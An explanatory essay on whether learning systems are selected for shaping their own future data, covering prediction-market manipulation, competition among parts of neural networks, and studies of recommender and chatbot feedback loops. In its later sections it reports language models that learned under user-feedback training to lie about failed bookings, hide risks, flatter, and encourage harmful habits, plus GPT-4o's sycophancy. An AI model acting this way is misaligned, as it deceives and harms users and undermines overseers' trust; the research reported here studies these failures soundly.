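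Large late trades would overturn some results whatever the traders' motives, so the table shows that the pushes changed results but not that anyone intended them to. The pattern of trading is better evidence of intent. The increase was sharpest when the contest was close, and about a quarter of the price movement in those periods reversed within ten seconds, which would be odd if the movement reflected real news.

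An innocent explanation is that dealers who had sold the contracts were buying Bitcoin to protect themselves from losses. Dai and colleagues reply that dealers would have bought gradually, and would have had almost nothing to protect when one side was already nearly certain to win.

Dai and colleagues also identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the periods with large pushes and roughly broke even in the others. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because an account had to make at least $2,000 in the pushed periods to count as a manipulator. Traders who were merely lucky in those periods could also qualify, and they would also tend to do no better than average in the others.

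A rule change provided a better test. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which was soon calculated over the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds had only about a sixth of its former effect. The unusual late trading largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes no longer helped underdogs win. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract had shown little sign of manipulation even under the old rule, with late trading up by only about 7%. A longer period gives ordinary trading more time to decide the result before anyone can push it.

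### How traders differ from hypotheses

A trader can notice a poorly guarded thermometer and think of a way to profit from it, whereas Bayes' rule can only raise the probability of a program that is already among the learner's hypotheses. The Paris and Bitcoin cases are therefore better evidence about learners whose hypotheses include programs that can plan than about learners with only simple hypotheses.

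Traders can also bring in money from outside. Among Kelly bettors in a closed market, a successful manipulator gradually takes the wealth of everyone who doesn't foresee the manipulation, until there is little left to win. On Polymarket, ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the periods with large pushes, but that is only about $31 per account on average, and new customers can replace those who leave. A learner would be similarly exposed to repeated manipulation if its operators kept adding naive hypotheses and giving them fresh weight.

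Traders can also be prosecuted, even when their bets win. Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, reports that a soldier faces charges over turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, though that case isn't about a rigged outcome. Bayes' rule can penalize a hypothesis only by reducing its weight, and a hypothesis that successfully manipulates its data gains weight.

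US law also requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The writer Molly White notes that death-related bets have special rules because of old concerns about assassination markets. The law professors Macey and Enriques (2026) would go further and exclude contracts on narrow outcomes that traders can influence or control. Similarly, we could avoid asking a learner questions whose answers its hypotheses could easily change.

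Finally, traders can anticipate manipulators. Dai and colleagues describe earlier laboratory experiments in which other traders expected biased orders and discounted them, so prices stayed accurate. In a theoretical model, manipulators can even make prices more accurate, because informed traders earn more by betting against them. But both results concern traders who manipulate a contract's price, and a trader who changes the outcome itself may be the best informed person in the market.

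Anticipating this second kind of manipulation doesn't necessarily protect ordinary traders from it. In Dai and colleagues' model, Bitcoin dealers know that someone who has bought a contract may try to push the price up at the end, so they raise their prices less in response to late purchases. This makes pushing less effective, but it also makes the final price less favorable to everyone who bought the contract. A manipulator can offset this by pushing the price up, while an ordinary buyer pays the same for the contract and wins less often.

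## Do parts of one neural network compete as hypotheses do?

Betting markets and Bayesian learners have separate competitors, each with its own record. Most AI systems today are neural networks, which have no explicit list of hypotheses. Training adjusts a single network until its outputs fit the data. The argument about manipulators applies inside a network only if the network's parts gain and lose influence as hypotheses do.

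Experiments on small networks show something similar. Several partial solutions are present when training begins, and a few of them take over. But this competition does not follow Bayes' rule, and the experiments used data that no part of the network could change.

### Changing a hypothesis instead of reweighting a list

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Engineers call these numbers weights or parameters, and "parameters" avoids confusion with the weights of hypotheses. Training by gradient descent measures the network's error, called the loss, on some examples, calculates which small change to the parameters would reduce the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats the process.

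In the earlier example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the Bayesian learner had hypotheses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and settled on 0.5. Gradient descent could start with a single forecast of 0.5 and move it to about 0.6, so there would be no population of hypotheses for selection to act on.

### Where the two processes meet

Gradient descent comes closer to natural selection when the parameters describe a whole distribution over hypotheses. In *Conjugate Natural Selection*, Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022) consider a learner with too many hypotheses to store a weight for each. It might describe the weights with a bell curve and adjust only the curve's centre and width. The replicator equation would usually give the weights a shape that no bell curve can match.

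Raab and colleagues prove that natural gradient descent approximates the replicator equation as closely as the chosen family of curves allows. The approximation is closest in the sense that the growth rates of the log weights have the smallest average squared error. Natural gradient descent measures a step by how much the distribution changes, rather than by how far the parameters move, as ordinary gradient descent does. When fitness is the log score, it is also the best available approximation to Bayesian updating.

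For example, suppose the coin learner can only hold weights in the ratio 1 : r : r², and can adjust r. The three weights start equal, and the coin lands heads. Under the replicator equation, the log weights would initially change at rates of −0.77, +0.15 and +0.62. No change in r can produce these rates. The natural gradient gives the closest rates that changing r can produce, which are −0.69, 0 and +0.69.

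This theorem doesn't apply directly to an ordinary network, whose parameters define one hypothesis rather than a distribution over many. But Grimmer (2026) proves in *Direct From Darwin* that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples, becomes a faithful simulation of asexual evolution if one adds random noise of a particular form. The noise depends on the mutation rate and on how the population's spread changes between generations, and the spread acts as the step size. Each organism in this simulation is a complete set of parameters, so the competition is between slightly different versions of the whole network. Whole networks also compete in methods that train many of them and copy the best ones.

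A mixture with adjustable weights is closer to competition within a network. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a model that combines several fixed ways of responding. Each component i has an adjustable score ηᵢ, and its weight is:

wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(ηⱼ)

Training changes the scores to raise the average reward, r̄. If component i earns an average reward of rᵢ, the two kinds of gradient give:

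Natural gradient: rate of change of ηᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Ordinary gradient: rate of change of ηᵢ = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

The natural gradient reproduces the replicator equation, with reward as fitness. The ordinary gradient has an extra factor of wᵢ, the component's weight, so a rare component's score barely changes even if it earns a high reward. Suppose one of two components is better. Reaching half the weight from one in a million takes it 3 times as long as from 1% under the natural gradient, but about 9,000 times as long under the ordinary gradient. A rare manipulator would therefore start even more slowly under the ordinary gradient than under Bayes' rule.

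The ordinary gradient also amplifies early leads. Suppose A and B are equally good and start with 30% and 20% of the weight, while a worse component, C, has the other 50%. Under the replicator equation, A always has 1.5 times as much weight as B. Under the ordinary gradient, A has 82% and B has 17% by the time C falls to 1%.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how the weight finally divides between tied components. In this model, all of it eventually goes to A. The scores always add up to the same total, so A's score rises without limit as C's falls. B's score has a ceiling, because the difference between e^(−η) for B and for A never changes.

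### Lottery tickets

In a real network, training changes the components as well as their weights. In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which suggested that this might not matter much. The full hypothesis, as stated in *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), is that a large network with random starting parameters contains a smaller subnetwork that could match the full network's accuracy in no more steps if trained alone from the same starting values. Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

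To find a ticket, researchers train the full network, remove the smallest parameters (typically the bottom 20%), and reset the rest to their starting values. They repeat this on the remaining parameters, and after ten rounds at 20%, about 11% of the original parameters are left.

Demski used this idea to extend the argument about manipulators to neural networks. If a large network is like a collection of hypotheses, training might mainly strengthen good tickets and weaken bad ones. In Demski's simplified model, each ticket has one neuron near the network's output, and gradient descent mostly adjusts how much weight each neuron gets. This model is nearly the same as the mixture with fixed components.

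But the hypothesis is only that a good subnetwork exists and would train well alone, not that training the full network works by picking it out. Researchers have to train the full network to identify the subnetwork, and then they have to train the subnetwork too.

The original version also had problems with larger networks. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) explains that in deeper networks the standard method finds tickets only if researchers reset the parameters to values from slightly after the start of training. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021) showed that resetting large networks to their starting values can work if the training method is stable enough. Its experiments also supported the view that retrained tickets end up in the same regions that the full network reached. If so, the choice of ticket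 partly reflects what the full network had already learned.

In a stronger result, the ticket needs no training. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes an image-recognition network with random parameters that contained a subnetwork as accurate as a smaller, fully trained network. Mathematicians later proved that a large enough random network contains an approximation to any given target network. Such a network resembles a long list of ready-made hypotheses. However, researchers found the subnetwork with an algorithm that searched for connections to keep, so its existence doesn't show that ordinary training would select it.

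### Circles that survive training

A study of simple arithmetic shows more clearly what is competing. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours instead of 12, 50 + 20 gives 11.

A network can solve this problem by arranging the numbers around a circle, so that adding a number means rotating by a matching angle. The step from each number to the next can be 1/59 of a turn, 2/59, and so on up to 29/59, which gives 29 different circles. Random starting parameters contain a faint version of every circle, but only three to five usually survive training.

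Ding and colleagues found that circles that started stronger were more likely to survive. Across 10 random starting arrangements, with 50 training runs for each, a circle's initial strength correlated with its survival rate at 0.85. They then changed the strength of one circle before training. It survived almost every time if it was much stronger than the rest, and rarely if it was much weaker. When they left only two circles with more than minimal strength, the stronger of the two always survived, but others that started with almost no strength sometimes grew strong again during training.

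Circles that grew faster in the first few steps also did better. A simple classifier that used both strength and early growth correctly sorted 83.8% of circles into survivors and losers. Unless the sample contained equal numbers of each, that is little or no better than predicting that every circle will die, which is right 83% to 90% of the time if three to five of 29 circles survive. The experiment in which Ding and colleagues altered a circle's strength is better evidence.

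The circles compete partly because of weight decay, a rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Without it, all the circles survived and the network failed on new sums. Fewer circles survived as Ding and colleagues increased weight decay, and more survived when the network had more room to represent each number.

But the circles also depend on each other, whereas a single hypothesis in a Bayesian learner can do the whole task without the others. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from a trained network, the network could not do the task. With two circles the error was still considerable, and with three it was almost zero.

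Ding and colleagues also tried to describe the circles' growth with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for interacting species. These equations include a term for every pair of circles, so with 29 circles each circle's equation has 464 adjustable numbers. They matched the measured growth rates closely but overfitted, and errors quickly built up when Ding and colleagues used them to calculate the course of training. A simpler linear version, with 30 numbers per circle, worked well:

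dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ

Here xᵢ is the strength of circle i, and aᵢⱼ is the effect of circle j on circle i. If each circle affected only itself and the constants bᵢ were zero, every circle would grow or shrink exponentially, and the circles' shares would follow the replicator equation exactly. Unlike Bayes' rule, the fitted equations also had terms for the circles' effects on each other, some helpful and some harmful.

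### A race without interference

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied how individual neurons change as a network learns the same kind of task. They trained a network with 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 23, for which there are 11 circles, each with its own frequency. Every neuron started with a mixture of all 11 frequencies and ended with one. Different neurons ended with different frequencies, and all 11 remained in the network as a whole.

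Each frequency has a strength α in the parameters leading into a neuron and a strength β in those leading out. The two patterns can also be out of step by an angle D. For small starting parameters, He and colleagues derive these approximate equations, where p is the size of the clock:

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

A frequency grows faster when it is stronger and better aligned, and training also reduces D. The winner therefore tends to be a frequency that starts out strong and with a small angle. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, although the tickets here are frequencies within a neuron.

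No other frequency appears in these equations, so the winner doesn't hold its rivals back at this stage. Independent growth is compatible with the replicator equation, since two strains of bacteria can change their shares of the total even in separate flasks. A frequency's growth rate, though, rises with its own strength. Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned and one starts with 90% of the other's strength. If the equations held for long enough, the leader would be 12 times as strong as its rival by the time the leader had grown a hundredfold. The lead between tied components in the mixture model grows in a similar way.

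He and colleagues use weight decay to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later succeeds on new ones. All the frequencies in a neuron grow while the network memorises. Weight decay then removes most of what remains of those that lost the competition, leaving a cleaner solution that works for sums the network has never seen.

### Competition through a shared error

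Parts of a network can also interfere with each other when the data is fixed, because they train on the same error. Suppose a network adds the contributions of two parts, A and B, and the correct total is 1. Either part could supply all of it. Both contributions start at 0.01 and grow at a percentage rate proportional to the remaining error, as in a simple two-layer network. A's percentage rate is always twice B's. When the total reaches 1, A contributes 0.90 and B contributes 0.10. The error is then zero, so B stops growing, although it would have reached 1 without A.

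He and colleagues observed a similar problem in one version of their network, where a few well-aligned neurons came to dominate the output and the others did not grow enough. In evolutionary terms, this is frequency dependence, because a part's growth depends on how much error the other parts leave uncorrected.

A part of a network that learns quickly can therefore beat one that would eventually predict better. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines networks that developed either a circuit for memorising or one for generalising, with few cases in between. A circuit is a group of connected parts that carries out an identifiable calculation. If the network learns which circuit to rely on faster than the circuits themselves improve, a small early lead decides the outcome. Shalizi's results on Bayesian learning, by contrast, concern which hypothesis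 scores best in the long run.

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) study a common example of shortcut learning. When the colour of a handwritten digit usually reveals the right answer, networks learn the colour first and the digit's shape later. Li and colleagues treat each training example as a player that pushes the network towards using either colour or shape. A push scores higher when it agrees with the overall change to the network, so its success depends on how the other examples push.

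In the model, training favours the colour shortcut when each step uses every example, and the shape when each step uses a small random batch. Smaller batches also reduced reliance on the shortcut in the experiments. But the proof assumes that separate subnetworks for colour and shape have already formed, so it cannot show that real networks divide this way.

The boundaries between competitors are often unclear. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) considers induction heads, circuits that find an earlier example of the current pattern and copy what came next. Each circuit uses two components in different layers, so a three-layer network with one suitable component per layer can form three circuits. Two of these helped each other because they used a shared component in the same way, while the third competed with both because it used the same layers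 differently. According to the paper, researchers still disagree about whether one can predict a winning subnetwork from the starting parameters.

Accuracy is also only part of what makes a circuit successful. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises one explanation of grokking, in which weight decay favours circuits that give equally confident answers with smaller parameters. In its own experiments, the learning rule determined how many neurons carried out the same algorithm. A network's parts therefore have no single measure of fitness like the log score.

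### When winning brings more data

In some networks, a part that does well receives more training examples. Many large language models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few specialised subnetworks called experts. An expert that is slightly better at first gets more text, improves with the extra training, and then gets even more. The other experts may hardly train at all, a problem engineers call routing collapse.

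Suppose expert A has trained on 110 examples and expert B on 100. The router divides new examples in proportion to the square of the number each expert has already trained on, so A initially gets 55% of them. If the split follows this rule exactly, B will never train on more than 1,100 examples in total. If the router instead divided examples in direct proportion to those numbers, A's share would stay at 52%.

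Engineers can prevent collapse by penalizing uneven use, limiting how many examples each expert may take, or adding randomness to the router so that it sometimes tries neglected experts. They can also lower the routing scores of overused experts and raise those of underused ones. This gives underused experts an advantage, as the pests in the earlier plant example did for the rarer variety. If the correction is too strong, however, the router sends examples to experts that are poorly suited to them.

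Competition for examples can also be useful. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) used it to divide an image-recognition network into modules that specialised in different groups of images, without reducing accuracy. According to the paper, this specialisation is not enough to show that the whole network computes in separate modules.

Routing collapse resembles the situation in the earlier argument because an expert's success changes what all the experts learn from. But the router only decides which expert receives each example, so a dominant expert doesn't make the text itself harder for its rivals to predict.

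### Could a part of a network change outside data?

In the most worrying version of Demski's argument, part of a network affects events so that the other parts predict them badly, and keeps its influence as a result. No one appears to have published a demonstration of this.

One objection is that parts of a network cannot compete this way over a fixed training set, because nothing they do changes the examples. Demski agrees, and applies the argument mainly to systems that keep learning while in use.

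Sceptics also point out that gradient descent would tend to remove harmful behaviour. It can weaken a harmful habit without changing the good forecasts, whereas Bayes' rule can only lower the weight of a whole hypothesis, so a program that forecasts well can keep the habit. Demski replies that a harmful ticket might still survive if it were the best one overall, because training would reward the ticket more often than punish it. This is more plausible if the habit and the good forecasts depend on the same parameters, because training can remove the habit separately if they depend on different ones.

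The rest of the network would also adapt. In the earlier model of log entries, the manipulator kept gaining because its rivals' predictions of the event never improved. In a network, a surprising event produces a large error, and training changes the other parts to predict the event better. The other parts may also share parameters with the manipulative part or supply calculations it needs, as the circles do in modular addition, so a part that made the others useless might fail too.

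Ordinary gradient descent can't directly teach this kind of manipulation either. It calculates how each parameter affects the loss through the network's own computation, but not how an output affects later data through the people who read it. Demski gives an artificial example in which the loss depends on an internal value in a way that the gradient calculation leaves out, so the parameters can cycle forever without reducing the loss. Influence that training doesn't account for may therefore cause aimless changes instead of a strategy. Reinforcement learning can reward a whole system for its later effects, but this doesn't require one part to gain at another's expense.

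These objections are weaker for a network that has learned how to learn, meaning that it can adapt to new information by changing its internal state while its parameters stay fixed. It might compare several explanations and favour those that have predicted best, which would be closer to Bayesian updating than gradient descent is. Demski suggests that the original problem could then return inside the network while it is in use. For that to happen, the explanations would also need some way to affect what the network observes next.

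## Have trained systems been found to shape their own future data?

Yes, but the clearest cases come from small simulations designed to allow it. Deployed chatbots have learned unwanted ways of pleasing their users, but the published studies don't show that training favoured these habits because they changed what users did later.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learning system's input data caused by its own outputs. Some systems are meant to cause such a shift. A good collision alarm, for example, prevents many of the collisions it predicts.

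Evidence about these shifts can support three different claims:

- The system's outputs changed the data it received later.
- The change improved the system's score.
- Training favoured the behaviour because it improved the score in this way.

Suppose a news site changes its audience by recommending angry articles that drive calmer readers away. If the remaining readers are easier to predict, the site's score rises. But training may have favoured angry articles only because they got more clicks at the time, in which case the more predictable audience is a side effect.

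### Two tests with a shortcut

In Krueger and colleagues' first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero at the next step.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an average loss of 2 per step. One that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number has an average loss of about 1.25 on that number and none on the first. The learner passes the test if it ignores this shortcut and predicts zero for both.

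The second test is a Prisoner's Dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more in the current round, but a learner that always defects earns −1/2 a round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the training algorithm to count only the current reward, so the learner should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure, even though it earns more in the long run, because it means training has rewarded an effect on the future that the setup was meant to exclude.

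Ordinary training almost always passed both tests.

### Copying the best learners

Population-based training, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, model this as selection and mutation. In their version, copying changes the share of each kind of learner as follows:

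new share = old share × e^fitness ÷ average of e^fitness

This is Bayes' rule with fitness in place of the log score. Borghi and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, strong enough selection moves the population's average settings towards the best ones. But they assume fitness depends only on the learner, whereas in the two tests it also depends on how the learner has already changed its environment.

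Learners often failed both tests when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. They failed more often when the population was larger (sizes ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners) and when copying was more frequent. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to take the shortcut, and frequent copying gives that learner more chances to spread.

One explanation is that copying rewards results over a whole interval, whereas ordinary training rewards only the current step. This can't be the full explanation, because learners also failed when copying happened after every step. The other explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to be in a better position. Its score doesn't show whether the reward came from its current move or its previous one.

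A small example, extended from one in the paper, shows how this can happen. Five learners all cooperate, and each earns 0. After each round, a copy of the best learner replaces the worst, and there is no other training. One learner then switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so a second learner becomes a copy of it. When both defect in the next round, each earns −1/2, while the cooperators still earn 0. Copies of cooperators then replace the defectors one at a time, and by the sixth round nobody defects.

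Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. For the first, they replaced copying with a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximised total reward over an interval. Learners then failed only when the interval was longer than one step.

They tested the second with Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action and involves no population. The learner usually repeated its last move, so most of its cooperation followed cooperation and most of its defection followed defection. This made cooperation look about as good as defection. In three of the five runs shown in the main text, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

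Only ten of the 30 runs failed in this way. All ten depended on a chosen starting point, in which the learner had a planted memory of low reward from defecting and began as if it had just cooperated. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. Selection among learners is therefore not the only way to get this behaviour, but the Q-learning result is fragile.

### Moving learners between environments

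Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates still improves its environment, but the benefit goes to the rival that arrives next. Cooperating therefore lowers a learner's own chance of being copied.

In the five-learner example, swapping reverses the result:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
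|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors without swapping | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Defectors with swapping | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

This is the earlier difference between separate and shared data streams, with cooperators as the investors and defectors as the free-riders.

In the experiments, swapping reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training, and Q-learning passed every time. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with copying after every step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

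Swapping also provides the best evidence about why the behaviour spread. Both tests were built so that a learner's outputs could affect its later data and improve its score, and the open question was whether training would select for this behaviour. The behaviour appeared when copying was added and mostly disappeared when swapping stopped learners from benefiting from their own influence, which is strong evidence that it succeeded because of that influence.

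### A simulated news site

The third experiment was a crude model of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrived, the system chose an article for the top position, and the reader clicked on something. The system's score was its accuracy in predicting clicks.

The article the system puts at the top affects later data, because readers become more interested in its topic and the types of reader who like the article visit more often. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader.

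Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without copying every ten steps. With copying, accuracy rose faster, and both the audience and its interests changed faster. Its interests also changed more overall.

A system might change its readers more simply because it predicts clicks better, so Krueger and colleagues also compared systems at equal accuracy. Copying was associated with larger changes when accuracy was above 60% and smaller changes when it was below. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit their influence. The comparison is imperfect because accuracy depends partly on the changes themselves, since clicks are easier to predict on a site with one type of reader.

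In this experiment, context swapping had no clear effect on how much readers changed when learners were copied, and it made learning worse when they weren't. Krueger and colleagues think swapping was unsuitable because the audiences grew apart, so a learner that suited one audience might not suit the next. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment still lacks the evidence that made the two smaller tests convincing. The system's outputs changed its readers, and this probably improved its score, but it is less certain that copying favoured systems because they changed their readers. The results held only if the audience started out mixed and its make-up changed faster than readers' interests.

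No direct replication of these experiments seems to have been published. The closest follow-ups use other systems. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites two later studies of recommender systems, from 2022 and 2023, that also found incentives to influence users in harmful ways. Most of the newer evidence, including that paper's own, concerns language models.

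### Better answers or easier questions?

A chatbot's users choose what to ask next partly based on its last answer, so its score can rise because its answers improve or because its users ask easier questions. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows how to separate these two causes. In its hypothetical example, all users start by asking a chatbot to write a routine email, and those who get an excellent reply move on to a difficult one.

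| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Difficult requests in the second round | 11% | 89% |
| Success in the second round | 83% | 72% |

The new model is at least as good on both kinds of request, but it scores about 11 percentage points lower in the second round. It would have scored 4.4 points higher on the old model's requests, but harder requests lowered its score by 15.6 points.

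The same effect can work in a model's favour. A chatbot that ended each reply by suggesting an easy follow-up could improve its success rate without getting better at anything. Li points out that a company could miss this if it looked only at the overall rate.

To measure the effect, researchers need to test both models on the same fixed set of requests and with live users. Li's paper is theoretical and does not test a trained system, but it explains why a better score in live use is weak evidence on its own.

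### Chatbots trained on real users' reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's chatbot to get more heart emojis from its users. They trained a separate model on a million examples from past conversations to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, each version of the chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

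| Weight on hearts in training | Change in the rate of hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye. The most strongly trained version sometimes said it in consecutive replies, mostly when the user's messages were unclear. Both trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

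Training couldn't have favoured saying goodbye for its effect on what users write next, or whether they write at all, though it very probably has such an effect. The reward came from a model of old conversations, which scored each reply without using any information about what the user did next. The chatbot had learned to imitate the moments when people give hearts. It clearly exploited a flawed score, but it didn't gain by changing its later data.

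Selection can also happen after training, when a company chooses which version to release. In a live test, each version talks to its own group of users, so the earlier argument about separate data streams applies.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which users' approval affected both a model's training and the decision to release it. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, using a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small live test liked it, and OpenAI released it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

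OpenAI believes that several changes in the update together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery, and that users' ratings probably added to the problem. If so, users' approval helped select the behaviour. OpenAI did not report whether flattery changed how people later used or rated the model, which a test of auto-induced shift would need to measure.

OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This may well reduce flattery, because people can come to regret advice that pleased them at first. But it also makes a model's score depend more on what happens to users after they read its replies. A long-term score could therefore also reward a model for changing what satisfies people, if that is easier than serving them well.

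*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's social chatbot models, which play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each launch, Meta collected conversations with the current model and used some of them to train the next one, so each model helped produce its successor's training data. In week-long live tests, seven of the eight models released to the public increased user engagement, by as much as 19.4% on one measure.

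Here the score measures what users do, so any improvement in the score is also a change in their behaviour. The tests don't show whether people talked more because the conversations were better or because the models had changed their habits. The same uncertainty applies to the video recommender in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which increased watch time by about 0.6% in live tests after training directly on users' feedback.

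Nie and colleagues limited one kind of feedback by capping each character at 3% of the conversations chosen for training. Without the cap, conversations with a popular character would have made up much of the next model's training data.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues studied user feedback in simulations, where they could look for behaviour that would be unethical to test on real people. They had other language models play the users and rate replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. In each round, they trained Llama to produce more replies like those in the best-rated conversations and fewer like those in the worst-rated.

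| Setting | Replies in each conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | 1 | To encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly with extreme views |
| Help with bookings | 2 | To lie about failed bookings or talk users out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | 2 | To leave out the risks, so that users were more likely to go ahead |

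In the first two settings, the user rates a single reply and the conversation ends. Williams and colleagues had also generated the users' opening messages in advance, so nothing the model wrote could change what it saw later. These results show that training can select flattery, but not that a model can shape its own future data.

In the setting with risky choices, the model's first reply affects the user's later rating. The reply influences whether the user goes ahead, and users who go ahead have a good experience and then give higher ratings. Training used the total rating for the conversation, so it could reward the first reply for its effect on the second rating. All three claims are therefore reasonable within the simulation. But Williams and colleagues built the link between risky behaviour and good ratings into the simulation, and they call this set-up unrealistic.

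This result is also less surprising than what Krueger and colleagues found, because reinforcement learning over a whole conversation is meant to reward a reply's later effects. In the earlier tests, copying introduced this kind of reward into training that was meant to exclude it.

If longer-term influence were the main cause of harmful behaviour, longer conversations should make it more common. In exploratory experiments, it was not much more common in conversations of up to ten steps than in those of one or two. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so it remains unclear whether longer-term influence is the main cause.

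They also tested whether a few susceptible users would be enough. In the therapy setting, they made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement, and gave the model background information about each user. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the others appropriate advice. After training, it scored about the same as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

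Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, this filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings but led it to discourage users from booking instead.

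These experiments had no real users. But Williams and colleagues cite a study from about the same time in which Jiaxin Wen and others found that training language models on human evaluators' ratings can teach them to mislead the evaluators about factual and coding questions.

### Models trained on their own output

A model can also change its later data directly if its output is used to train the next version, which researchers call a self-consuming loop. In an early study of language models, *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) used logical expressions so that they could check every answer. The models continued to produce correct expressions, but the expressions became less varied. Adding fresh data slowed this decline but did not stop it.

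When each generation of a model is trained on the previous generation's outputs, those outputs change the later data by definition. Variety can be lost without selection, because rare outputs can disappear by chance when each generation learns from a limited sample, just as rare types can in a finite population.

Selection enters when people choose which outputs to keep. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse a loop in which users pick their favourite from several outputs and the next model trains on the winners. When users choose from a very large number of outputs, the share of each output x changes as follows:

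new share of x = old share of x × e^(τr(x)) ÷ average of e^(τr)

Here r(x) is how well the output x matches users' preferences, and τ is how consistently users choose the best match. The formula again has the form of Bayes' rule. But Wei and colleagues also assume that users' preferences move towards what the model typically produces, which makes the process frequency-dependent.

For example, suppose a model produces two unrelated styles, A and B, and 55% of its output is in style A. Users have no preference at first, and if they never developed one, the shares would stay the same. But if τ is 1 and users' preferences move halfway towards the model's current mix in each round, style A makes up 95% of the output after ten rounds. Whichever style starts with the larger share takes over, as with the pollinators in the earlier plant example.

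Wei and colleagues prove that any single output can take over completely if it starts with a large enough lead and no other output has the same features. They also prove that if enough data from a fixed outside source is mixed in, the final result no longer depends on the starting point. In the example, if half of each round's training data came from an outside source with equal amounts of A and B, their shares would return to half each.

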